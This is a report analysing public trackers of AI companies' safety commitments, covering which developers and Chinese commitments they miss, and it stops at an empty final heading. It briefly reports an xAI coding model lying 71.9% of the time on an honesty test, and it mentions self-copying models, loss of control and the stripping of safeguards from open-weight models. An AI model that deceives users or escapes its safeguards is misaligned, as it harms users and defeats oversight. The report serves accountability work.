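# Coverage gaps of public trackers of AI company commitments

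## What do public trackers of AI company commitments look at?

Public trackers of AI company commitments are websites and reports that record AI companies' public safety promises about how they will develop, test, secure or release their models. They also cover changes to those promises or compliance with them. Nonprofits run most of the trackers, and one person ran a well-known one alone. Trackers usually rely on document-based monitoring, in which the people who run them read policies, blog posts and system cards (reports that developers publish with a model on its capabilities, tests and safeguards) and judge the company from those texts, without access to its internal records.

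### The White House and Seoul commitments

Much of what trackers follow comes from two sets of promises that companies made to governments. The first dates from July 2023, when the Biden administration gathered seven companies in Washington. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of their eight commitments. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the firm attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks with governments and one another, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from thieves and insiders, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to develop ways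 to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish a report on every significant new model, give priority to research on societal risks, and build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of these commitments are much easier to check than others. Anyone can find out whether a company published a report with a given model, but a promise to "prioritize research" doesn't specify what would count as breaking it. Two limits in the text also matter for tracking. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to models more powerful overall than the best models of mid-2023, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. And the companies intended the commitments to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so people can disagree about when they lapse.

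The second set is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists sixteen signatories, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Naver and China's Zhipu.ai. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported.

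The Seoul text repeats all eight White House promises in short form and adds more demanding ones. According to AGORA's copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promises to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, to explain how it will keep risks below them, and "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot. Each also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a document in which a company states which model capabilities it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them.

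Two clauses loosen this. Companies may change their approach if they publicly explain the change. They must also tell the public how they carry out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should share whatever they withhold with "trusted actors" such as their home governments. A company could therefore meet all its commitments without an outside reader being able to tell.

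### What a safety framework contains

METR, a nonprofit that studies the dangerous capabilities of AI models, first proposed such a framework in 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one. The core of each framework is a set of if-then rules. OpenAI's, for example, defines "High" biological capability as the ability to give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known biological threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches this level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, which includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, safeguards are also required during development.

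METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) breaks the twelve documents into nine elements and counts how many have each. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability, and a procedure for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine include a testing schedule, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven include an intention to run tests that draw out the model's full capabilities. The thresholds and the measures they trigger depend on such testing, because a weak test can miss that a model has crossed a threshold.

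Counts of this kind record that an element is present but are a poor measure of how firmly the company has bound itself. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, found that most of the twelve frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions like pausing development, and often leave unclear who makes the final decision. Such wording can leave someone who has read the whole document unable to tell whether the company has broken it.

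### From promise to result

A full check of a commitment would have to cover four links: the promise, the published policy that spells it out, the company's practice, and the result in the world. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written by Gallagher for the watchdog group The Midas Project, describes a case that illustrates these links. Elon Musk's company xAI promised to publish a safety framework when it signed the Seoul commitments. In August 2025, six months late, it published a reasonably complete one, which included a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on MASK. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Checking the fourth link would require evidence from actual use of whether the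 model deceived programmers.

A company's published policy, its practices and the safety of its releases can each fall short separately. A company may publish a strict policy and ignore it, or work carefully and publish very little. It may also follow its policy exactly and still release something dangerous because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, it set the policy's threshold too high.

### The main trackers

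The simplest kind of tracker is a list. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the Seoul signatories and the frameworks they have published, which shows whether each company has turned its promise into a policy. A December 2025 version lists twelve policies and names six signatories that had published none. It also notes two awkward cases. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on devices. METR adds that it does not endorse the substance of the documents it lists. The list was still current in 2026, when METR's *Published company policies* showed version 3.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

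A change monitor compares successive versions of a company's published policies and reports the differences. The Midas Project's Watchtower does this and also reports apparent violations, so it covers some of what companies do, depending on what they disclose. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and classed it as highly capable in cybersecurity. In Watchtower's reading of OpenAI's framework, that classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). The evidence of a shortfall came from OpenAI's own safety report, where the company acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous. As Gallagher notes, no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released.

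The other trackers are scorecards, which grade companies against a fixed list of criteria. The Midas Project also has one, the Seoul Tracker, which grades the sixteen original signatories on the frameworks they had promised by 10 February 2025. The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the sixteen had failed to fulfil every component of the promise in public. Six received an F, and Anthropic had the highest grade, a B-.

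SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has a narrower focus but goes much deeper. Its researchers scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave firm promises more credit than discretionary ones. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The standard is deliberately high, but a company that adopted its peers' best provision on each criterion would score 51%.

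For its first edition, in 2024, SaferAI used every public document it could find. The second edition uses only frameworks, partly because large companies publish more and a wider search would favour them. Stelling and colleagues accept that they may therefore underrate a firm with strong practices but documents that lack detail, and overrate one with detailed promises but poor follow-through.

The evidence a tracker counts can change how companies rank. SaferAI's ratings put Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counted safety research and other activity, put Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to Meta's more explicit written commitments on modelling threats and on monitoring models after release. Both rankings can be right because they measure different things, but a reader who wants to know which firm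 is "better on safety" could draw opposite conclusions from them.

AI Lab Watch was the work of one person. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, described the site at its launch as unfunded and unaffiliated. It lists actions that AI companies could take to reduce extreme risks, and scores seven companies on public information about whether they take them. For example, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 32% and Meta zero for sharing information about risks. Because the criteria are based on what companies ought to do, a company can lose points for not doing something it never promised to do. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman described the site as mainly a collection of information, and did not "feel great" about the numbers but thought they were much better than nothing. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

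The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the broadest scorecard, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), twice a year. The index partly covers all four links, with criteria on companies' adherence to the Seoul commitments, the quality of their frameworks, the tests they have carried out, and the measured behaviour of their models.

| Tracker | Operator | Firms covered | Evidence used | Links covered | Last update |
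|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watchtower | The Midas Project | Major AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Policy texts, system cards, companies' replies to questions | Policy, some practice | No single date; cases run to at least February 2026 |
| Seoul Tracker | The Midas Project | 16 original Seoul signatories | Published frameworks | Promise, policy | Released February 2025; no later date established |
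| List of safety policies | METR | Companies with published policies (12 in December 2025) | The policies themselves | Promise, policy | 2026; shows version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy |
| Risk management ratings | SaferAI | 12 in the 2025 study | Frameworks only | Policy | July 2026 |
| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman | 7 | Public information of all kinds | Policy, practice as disclosed | 15 September 2025; no longer maintained |
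| AI Safety Index | FLI | 9 | Public documents, news reports, benchmarks, company survey | Parts of all four | July 2026; evidence to 3 June 2026 |

None of these projects routinely runs behavioural audits, in which outsiders test a model repeatedly to learn how it behaves and whether that has changed. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes one such audit system, AI Watchman, which asks models from OpenAI and DeepSeek about more than 400 social issues and records which questions they refuse. AI Watchman could detect changes in company policy, including some that the companies had not announced and that a tracker comparing documents would miss.

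### How the FLI Index reaches its grades

The Summer 2026 edition of the Index, released in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators, or scorecard criteria. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment (six), current harms (nine), safety frameworks (four), existential safety (four), governance and accountability (four) and information sharing (ten). Thirty-five come from the previous edition, and the two new ones cover major safety incidents and military use.

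FLI's staff first collected system cards, research papers, policies, interviews, news reports and benchmark results up to 3 June 2026. They also drew on other trackers. The four indicators on safety frameworks follow SaferAI's scheme and use evidence SaferAI supplied, and the record of companies' safety research builds on AI Lab Watch. The Index is scored separately from both projects but shares some of their evidence, so its agreement with either one is weaker confirmation than it looks.

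In April, FLI sent each company a 35-question survey on matters that companies seldom disclose, such as whistleblower protection, outside testing before release, and internal use of new models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai, a Seoul signatory) replied, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

Seven outside experts then graded the evidence, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Yi Zeng and the governance scholar Robert Trager. Each expert gave every company letter grades in the domains closest to their own field, judging against an absolute standard. FLI set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one expert could treat an indicator as decisive while another ignored it. FLI averaged the experts' grades to score each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score on a scale from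 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 (C+), and Mistral scored lowest, with 0.33.

Each domain therefore makes up a sixth of the overall grade, and the one on safety frameworks counts no more than the one that includes user privacy and military contracts. The overall grade measures more than whether a company keeps its promises. News coverage can blur this distinction. For example, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) gave the overall ranking under a headline about pledges. The Index did support the headline, since the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. But the reviewers found this by reading what the companies had written at different times, and the letter grades do not show it separately.

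Openness also affects the grade in more than one way. It provides evidence for grading, and it is graded in its own domain, where one indicator is whether the company answered FLI's survey. The five companies that answered ranked in the top five. Careful companies may be more likely to answer, or answering may raise a company's grade, and it isn't possible to tell which from the scores alone. Fifth and sixth place were only 0.01 apart, with Z.ai at 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud at 0.87.

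The Future of Life Institute (FLI) writes that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety work. It cannot independently verify individual claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", a limitation it calls significant given the stakes. Its survey does not solve this problem, because the answers also come from the companies. Benchmarks and news reports help because they come from outside the companies, but FLI treats its benchmark results as a floor and says its evidence probably understates the harm AI systems do.

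For example, protecting unreleased model weights was one of the eight White House commitments, the Seoul text repeats it, and eleven of the twelve frameworks contain it. But FLI does not grade how much companies invest in that protection, because they rarely disclose it. Instead, it looks at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. AI Lab Watch scored companies on whether they were preparing to protect weights and code against the most capable state attackers, and on its final scorecard Stein-Perlman gave no company more than 5%.

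## Which developers do the trackers leave out?

Trackers usually include companies that have signed a pledge, published a safety framework, or made a model that ranks near the top of a leaderboard. Each criterion leaves out a different group of developers, and some well-funded labs meet none of them.

### How companies get onto the lists

For the Seoul Tracker, the Midas Project graded only the original Seoul signatories, so the tracker omits any company that never signed, however powerful its models are. It also omits the four companies that joined later, although two of them, Nvidia and the coding start-up Magic, have published frameworks.

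Pledges can also bring in companies that few people think of as leading AI developers. Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce were in the second group to sign the White House commitments, in September 2023. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, a 2025 study by Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues scored sixteen White House signatories on compliance and found an average of 53%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, which implies about 41% for the other nine. The later signatories may have published less rather than behaved worse, but anyone who followed only the original seven would have had a much better impression of how well such promises work.

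SaferAI rates only companies that have published a framework. Stelling and colleagues rated the twelve Seoul signatories that had done so, which brought in small developers such as Magic and Cohere. But a company can avoid a bad score under this rule by publishing nothing. Cohere published a thin framework and came last, while Mistral, which had made the same promise at Seoul, published none and received no score.

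FLI selects companies mainly by the capability of their models. For the Summer 2026 edition of its Index, it used the 11 April rankings from Arena, a site where users compare answers from anonymous models and vote for the better one. It also considered whether companies were still investing in frontier models, and included at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but FLI kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment in research.

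The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) covered seven companies. The institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), published that December, added Alibaba Cloud, and Mistral became the ninth company in 2026. The index still leaves out Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, although all three have published frameworks.

An Arena ranking is also an imperfect guide to danger. Users can only vote on models they can try, so a lab that keeps its models private never qualifies. Specialised systems don't qualify either, because Arena compares chat answers. These systems include biological design tools, which G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, mentions in the framework that METR excerpts.

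### How many companies have published a framework?

In November 2026, METR's comparison of frameworks still gave the December 2025 count of twelve and analysed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. METR's separate index of policies is more current and lists version 3.4, so the count of twelve may be out of date.

As of June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, FLI still found no full published framework from Mistral or Z.ai. It doesn't cover 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax or the Technology Innovation Institute, the other four signatories that METR had listed as publishing nothing. If none of the twelve has withdrawn its policy, between twelve and sixteen signatories had published policies in mid-2026, not counting the partial documents from IBM and Samsung.

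### Coverage of 23 developers

The table below shows which trackers include each of 23 developers. It combines the Seoul Tracker's sixteen companies, METR's list of signatories, SaferAI's ratings, the final seven companies on Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, and the Summer 2026 FLI Index. The METR column shows the list as of December 2025.

| Developer | Base | Seoul Tracker | METR's list | SaferAI score | AI Lab Watch | FLI grade |
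|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Yes | Framework | 34% | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | US | Yes | Framework | 33% | Yes | C |
| Google DeepMind | UK/US | Yes | Framework | 20% | Yes | C |
| Meta | US | Yes | Framework | 21% | Yes | D+ |
| xAI | US | Yes | Framework | 16% | Yes | F |
| Microsoft | US | Yes | Framework | 18% | Yes | – |
| Amazon | US | Yes | Framework | 18% | – | – |
| Nvidia | US | – | Framework | 16% | – | – |
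| Magic | US | – | Framework | 11% | – | – |
| Cohere | Canada | Yes | Framework | 8% | – | – |
| Naver | South Korea | Yes | Framework | 10% | – | – |
| Samsung | South Korea | Yes | On-device framework only | – | – | – |
| G42 | UAE | Yes | Framework | 24% | – | – |
| Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | Yes | Signed, none published | – | – | – |
| Mistral | France | Yes | Signed, none published | – | – | F |
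| Z.ai | China | Yes | Signed, none published | – | – | D- |
| DeepSeek | China | – | – | – | Yes | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | – | – | – | – | D- |
| Safe Superintelligence | US/Israel | – | – | – | – | – |
| Thinking Machines | US | – | – | – | – | – |
| Reflection AI | US | – | – | – | – | – |
| Sakana AI | Japan | – | – | – | – | – |
| Sarvam AI | India | – | – | – | – | – |

Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear in every column. Five of the other companies receive no assessments. Watchtower isn't in the table because it reports individual cases rather than grading a fixed list, but its coverage is similarly concentrated. The apparent violations that Gallagher describes all concern Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI.

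### Smaller and newer labs

Magic, a small lab, has published fairly specific promises. Its policy names four threats: cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that copy themselves and survive without human help, and assistance with biological weapons. In the text METR quotes, Magic commits to developing detailed tests for these capabilities before it deploys frontier coding models.

METR recorded Magic's promise to develop the tests, and SaferAI scored the document, but neither project checks whether Magic developed them. The two scorecards that do consider companies' practice, AI Lab Watch and the FLI Index, don't cover Magic.

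Reflection AI, an American start-up that makes open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), has had even less scrutiny. Turing Post reports that Reflection announced its first such model, Beam, on 5 October 2026 and released the weights eleven days later. Beam has 501 billion parameters, about 23 billion of which are active for each piece of text it processes, and its licence allows almost any use. The company was already prominent by then, having been valued at $25 billion in April and later agreed to buy up to $6.3 billion of computing power from SpaceX.

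Reflection has made some public statements about safety. eeNews Europe's *Reflection raises 2b to build frontier open intelligence* describes the company's argument that openness makes AI safer. Reflection AI's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff* is more specific, requiring the person hired to check that every release meets "the lab's risk thresholds" before it ships. This suggests that Reflection has or plans to have internal thresholds, but the advertisement doesn't describe them. A duty in a job description is also weaker than a public promise. None of the five lists in the table includes Reflection, so none records either statement.

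Trackers leave out some developers partly because of timing. FLI chose its companies six months before Beam came out, and Stein-Perlman had stopped updating AI Lab Watch a year earlier. Established developers can also release models after the selection, as DeepSeek did with V4. But past rankings can't predict a company's first release, and a developer can't take back a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

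The five lists also omit Databricks and Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024. In *Ranking the AI Giants*, a report for the investment-data firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) includes both in a "Frontier Five" of private AI companies, alongside Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI, and calls Safe Superintelligence "the pure research bet". PitchBook was comparing businesses, so inclusion isn't evidence that a company has a dangerous model. But a lab devoted to research could make a lot of progress without producing anything a leaderboard could rank.

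### Developers outside the United States and China

FLI's regional rule guarantees a place for Asia, but three Chinese companies already fill it, so the rule doesn't help developers in South Korea, Japan, India or the Gulf. These developers can get onto the other lists by signing a pledge or publishing a policy, but none of the twenty Seoul signatories is Japanese or Indian. FLI says it plans to cover more regions.

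The Gulf has two signatories, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42. The institute, a government-backed research centre in Abu Dhabi, had published no framework by December 2025. G42 published one that came third in SaferAI's ratings, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. On risk governance, which covers matters such as who makes decisions and who audits them, G42 scored 38%, second only to Anthropic's 49%.

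G42's result needs some caution because SaferAI helped write the framework it later scored. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for each score so readers can check them. A larger problem is that no tracker in the table covers whether G42 follows the framework.

South Korea's Naver scored 10%. METR finds that Naver's framework includes conditions for halting deployment but no capability thresholds, so outsiders have little basis for predicting when the company would halt. SaferAI does not rate Samsung's on-device framework.

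Mistral signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 but did not receive a detailed assessment until the FLI Index first graded it in July 2026. During those two years, the Seoul Tracker and METR showed that Mistral had failed to publish a framework, but neither showed how its models performed on safety tests.

Language may also limit how many developers trackers can add. A translation can easily blur the difference between "we will" and "we may consider", and that difference affects SaferAI's scores. To score a Japanese or Korean policy in the same way, SaferAI would need someone who knew both the language and how companies in that country normally express an obligation. Machine translation would be enough to establish that a policy existed, but not to compare its firmness with Anthropic's.

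### Companies that have promised nothing

Trackers can report a violation only when a company has made a commitment. Watchtower could report xAI's coding model as an apparent violation because xAI had published a limit on lying. Without that limit, the model would have been just as dishonest, but Watchtower would have had no violation to report.

A count of violations is hard to interpret without a count of promises. A company that made ten promises and kept them all has zero violations, and so does a company that made no promises. The first company's violation rate is 0 out of 10, but the second's is undefined (0 out of 0), so it can't be used to judge that company's reliability.

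Mistral and DeepSeek both received an F for safety frameworks in the FLI Index, but only Mistral had broken a commitment made at Seoul. It had promised to publish a framework and missed the deadline. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, though it may have made other promises in China.

Scorecards that don't depend on promises can avoid this problem. Stein-Perlman, for example, gave DeepSeek 0% both for sharing information about risks and for planning for dangerous capabilities. But these scorecards cover only some companies, mostly well-known ones.

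Public pressure is another way to deal with a silent company. *Announcing The Midas Project* (Johnston, 2024) introduced the group with a campaign against Cognition, a fast-growing start-up that makes autonomous coding agents. Johnston complained that Cognition had told the public "virtually nothing" about how, or even whether, it would evaluate its products' risks. A change monitor would have had almost no text to compare, but a campaign could press Cognition to make commitments that people could later check.

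### Is a short list enough?

There are good reasons to keep a tracker's list short. If the most capable models can do the most damage, a few companies account for much of the danger, and a tracker should cover them first. Staff time is also limited. Stelling and colleagues made 780 judgements for their twelve companies and wrote more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions. Adding one company would require another 65 judgements and, at the same level of detail, over 8,000 words. The researchers would also have to check that the new scores were consistent with the old ones.

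FLI's short list includes DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral, which all release open-weight models. One could reasonably argue that these are the open-weight developers that matter most, and that adding dozens of weaker ones would take time away from the companies most likely to cause a catastrophe.

This argument is strongest for accidents inside the leading labs, such as losing control of a new and unusually capable system. It is weaker for misuse, because an attacker can choose which model to use. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, makes this point in the subtitle of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026): "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to get each model to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

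If several models can give such help, the difficulty of getting it depends on the model whose safeguards are easiest to bypass, not on the average or best-known model. Strengthening the safeguards on nine models achieves little if a tenth is just as useful to the attacker and has weak safeguards. If a model's weights are open, the attacker can also retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't cut off access. FAR.AI tested only four leading models, so its first results can't establish which model has the weakest safeguards.

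The omissions matter mainly if models from outside the lists are capable enough to be useful to an attacker. Leaderboard ranks don't show this because they only compare models with each other, while the danger depends on what a model can do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A model released in late 2026 that was a year behind the leaders could be about as capable as those models, so it might need the same safeguards even if it ranked well outside the top ten.

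Beam's size doesn't establish that it has such capabilities, and an outsider would need test results to find out. Government checks may not supply them, since the White House has exempted American open-weight models from pre-release security reviews, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Reflection may have tested Beam thoroughly, but the trackers in the table don't show whether it did.

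A tracker could reduce this gap without grading every developer in depth. For each company that releases a large model, it could record whether the company has published a safety framework, whether it released a system card with the model, and whether that card reports tests for dangerous capabilities. Covering fifty companies would take 150 simple checks, far less work than SaferAI's 780 graded judgements. Small developers could start from the example framework METR has drafted for companies whose models are not yet at the frontier.

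## What do English-language trackers miss about Chinese developers?

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a set of AI safety commitments that most English-language trackers aren't designed to record. Most of these trackers start from the Seoul commitments or from published frameworks, so they can miss a Chinese company's public promises, its Chinese-language reports on those promises and the safety documents it files with a regulator.

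### The December 2024 commitments

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) contains six commitments. The alliance is an industry group that works under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank under the same ministry, drafted the commitments and runs the alliance's secretariat. The first signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Z.ai. By January 2026 the commitments had 22 signatories, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a Chinese-language report on AI safety governance.

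Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI, three of the original seventeen, have also signed the Seoul commitments. Of the seventeen, only those three, Alibaba and DeepSeek appear in the Seoul Tracker, METR's list, SaferAI's ratings, AI Lab Watch or the FLI Index. The twelve that appear in none of them include Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Volcano Engine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

Even finding a company's name can be difficult. The English copy of the commitments in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, translates the signatories' registered names literally. DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest", 01.AI as "Zero One Everything", and MiniMax under its registered name, Shanghai Xiyu. Someone searching that copy for "DeepSeek" would find nothing and might conclude that the company hadn't signed.

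### How they compare with the Seoul commitments

In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) compared the Chinese commitments with the Seoul ones for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Some of the wording is identical, and Singer concludes that the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one. The table below compares them by subject, with the number of each Chinese commitment in brackets.

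| Subject | Chinese commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Name a safety leader and set up specialist teams (I) | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources |
| Limits on risk | Define "realistic" risk baselines (I) | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, don't develop or deploy a model that would exceed them |
| Open-source models | Take appropriate safety measures (I) | No separate commitment |
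| Testing | Red-team models before release or update, and test large models in fields such as healthcare, finance and law (II) | Red-team models and assess severe risks, including before deployment |
| Data | Detect poisoned training data, encrypt business data and control access to it (III) | No separate commitment |
| Security | Monitor hardware and software, run penetration tests and prepare for incidents (IV) | Protect unreleased model weights from thieves and insiders |
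| Openness | Disclose safety measures and each model's capabilities, limits and risks (V) | Disclose similar information and publish a safety framework by February 2025 |
| Research | Study risks from agents and robots, and share the findings (VI) | Give priority to research on societal risks |
| Marking AI-generated content | None | Develop ways to mark sound and images |
| Flaws found by outsiders | None | Encourage outsiders to find and report them |

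The largest difference is that Chinese signatories don't promise to stop development or deployment, however dangerous a model turns out to be. They promise to define risk baselines and plan how they will reduce risks, but a company could set its baseline at a level its current models already meet. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it welcomed AI, after an earlier crackdown on technology companies.

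The testing commitments also differ in their priorities. A Chinese company could satisfy much of Commitment II by checking that its model gives reliable medical and legal answers, without testing whether the model helps someone make a biological weapon. But the Chinese text covers data security in more detail and includes a specific promise about open-source releases, which matters because several signatories, including DeepSeek, release their models' weights.

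The Chinese commitments don't mention marking AI-generated content, but this omission matters less than it appears to because China adopted binding rules on labelling such content in 2025. A tracker that counted only voluntary promises would give Chinese companies lower scores for not promising something the law requires.

Trackers can check whether a company kept the Seoul promise to publish a framework by a set date. The Chinese commitments are harder to track in this respect because signatories promise to disclose their safety measures "proactively", with no deadline or required document, so a company that has disclosed very little isn't clearly late.

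Chinese companies' pledges may still have more force than a voluntary pledge would in the United States. Singer points out that the same alliance produced an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020 that later formed a basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that expects its promise to become law has a reason to prepare early. An outsider can't tell from the promise how much pressure the ministry is applying.

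### What changed in July 2025

CAICT and several research institutions launched an extended version through the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. CnAISDA is a network of Chinese institutions that mainly represents the country in international discussions of AI safety. Its *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) keeps the first five commitments almost unchanged and adds a seventh, on international cooperation and public education about AI.

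CAICT's announcement says the new version adds the prevention of frontier risks, but the two English texts show a more mixed change. The December version of Commitment VI mentions bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. The July version drops those examples and concentrates on misuse in high-risk situations. Its promise about people misusing AI is clearer, but it no longer mentions systems that escape control. A monitor that tracked changes to Chinese industry commitments could have reported this, as Watchtower does for American companies' policies.

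A monitor that worked only in English could also report changes that never happened. Both Chinese titles of the commitments use *anquan* (安全), which can mean safety or security, and the later title only adds "China" and "framework". In English, the title went from "Safety Commitments" to "Security and Safety Commitments Framework", which looks like a shift towards security.

### Did Chinese companies keep their promises?

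AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* claims that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round of Chinese commitments, the July 2025 framework. A reader objected that the second round was only the industry alliance's plan for future work, so companies hadn't signed it. The reader added that DeepSeek and other major companies had disclosed that same month, on a CAICT website, how they were carrying out the original commitments.

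The objection doesn't affect the claim about Seoul, because DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments and the disclosures concern the Chinese commitments. None of the three Chinese companies that signed in Seoul was on METR's list of published frameworks in December 2025. Publishing a framework was part of the promise, so a company without one hadn't fulfilled it, however good its safety work was.

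One tracker may have credited a Chinese developer with a framework it had not published. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed Z.ai's framework as published, with implementation in progress, but its July 2026 Index listed the framework as not published. Z.ai may have withdrawn a document, but an error in the earlier record is more likely, since METR's December 2025 list has no framework from Z.ai. FLI based some of its other 2025 entries on companies' survey answers, so Z.ai's entry may also have come from the company.

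The claim about DeepSeek is much weaker. According to CAICT's announcement, a university and research institutes launched the July framework. The announcement mentions companies that have signed, but neither it nor the framework lists them. DeepSeek's absence from the launch would therefore be poor evidence that it had backed away from its earlier promises.

The reader was also partly wrong, because the July framework has seven commitments in the same form as the original six. Only CAICT's announcement, which lists company disclosures and testing as the next steps, resembles a work plan.

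FLI's account of who signed is inconsistent. The headings in its July 2026 grading sheets list DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba as signatories of the July 2025 framework, but the text below them refers to the 2024 commitments. If the headings were correct, AI Frontiers would be wrong about DeepSeek. The list of first signatories confirms only that DeepSeek signed in December 2024.

### What the companies disclosed

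In the July 2025 disclosures, CAICT reports, 18 companies described 43 practices covering all six of the original commitments. The practices include organising safety teams, managing risks, setting risk baselines, red-teaming models and responding to emergencies. CAICT's summary doesn't name the companies, so the evidence that DeepSeek was among them is the reader's statement. The site that hosts the individual entries did not load in late 2026.

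The 18 companies' disclosures contain 43 entries, an average of between two and three practices per company. If each company had described one practice for each of the six commitments, there would have been 108. Unless single entries covered several commitments, most companies left some of the commitments out. They may have kept those commitments anyway, but they gave the public no evidence of it.

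Outsiders can check a disclosure only if it is specific enough. For example, CAICT's report describes how iFlytek, one of the original signatories, audits the code of its training platform and runs penetration tests to find vulnerabilities. An outsider can't tell from this description how often iFlytek runs the tests or whether it fixes what they find. A useful entry would give the model, date, method and result, so others could repeat the test or notice if the developer skipped it for a later model.

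CAICT itself treats verification as unfinished. Its January 2026 report recommends testing, controlled trials and cooperation with third parties, partly to ensure that companies' disclosures are true. CAICT also isn't a fully independent judge, because it drafted the commitments, collected the disclosures and reported on the commitments' success. It thanks Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent for their help with the report.

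The report's examples suggest where Chinese companies' published safety work is thinnest. CAICT illustrates basic safety requirements with Alibaba's handling of personal information, content, model security and intellectual property, but uses OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to illustrate limits on severe risks. Its examples of tests for deceptive models also come mainly from Western organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Apollo Research. Chinese companies may do similar work without publishing it, but CAICT, a Chinese institute with close ties to the industry, would have had good reason to include a Chinese example if it knew of one.

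### Safety documents that go to regulators
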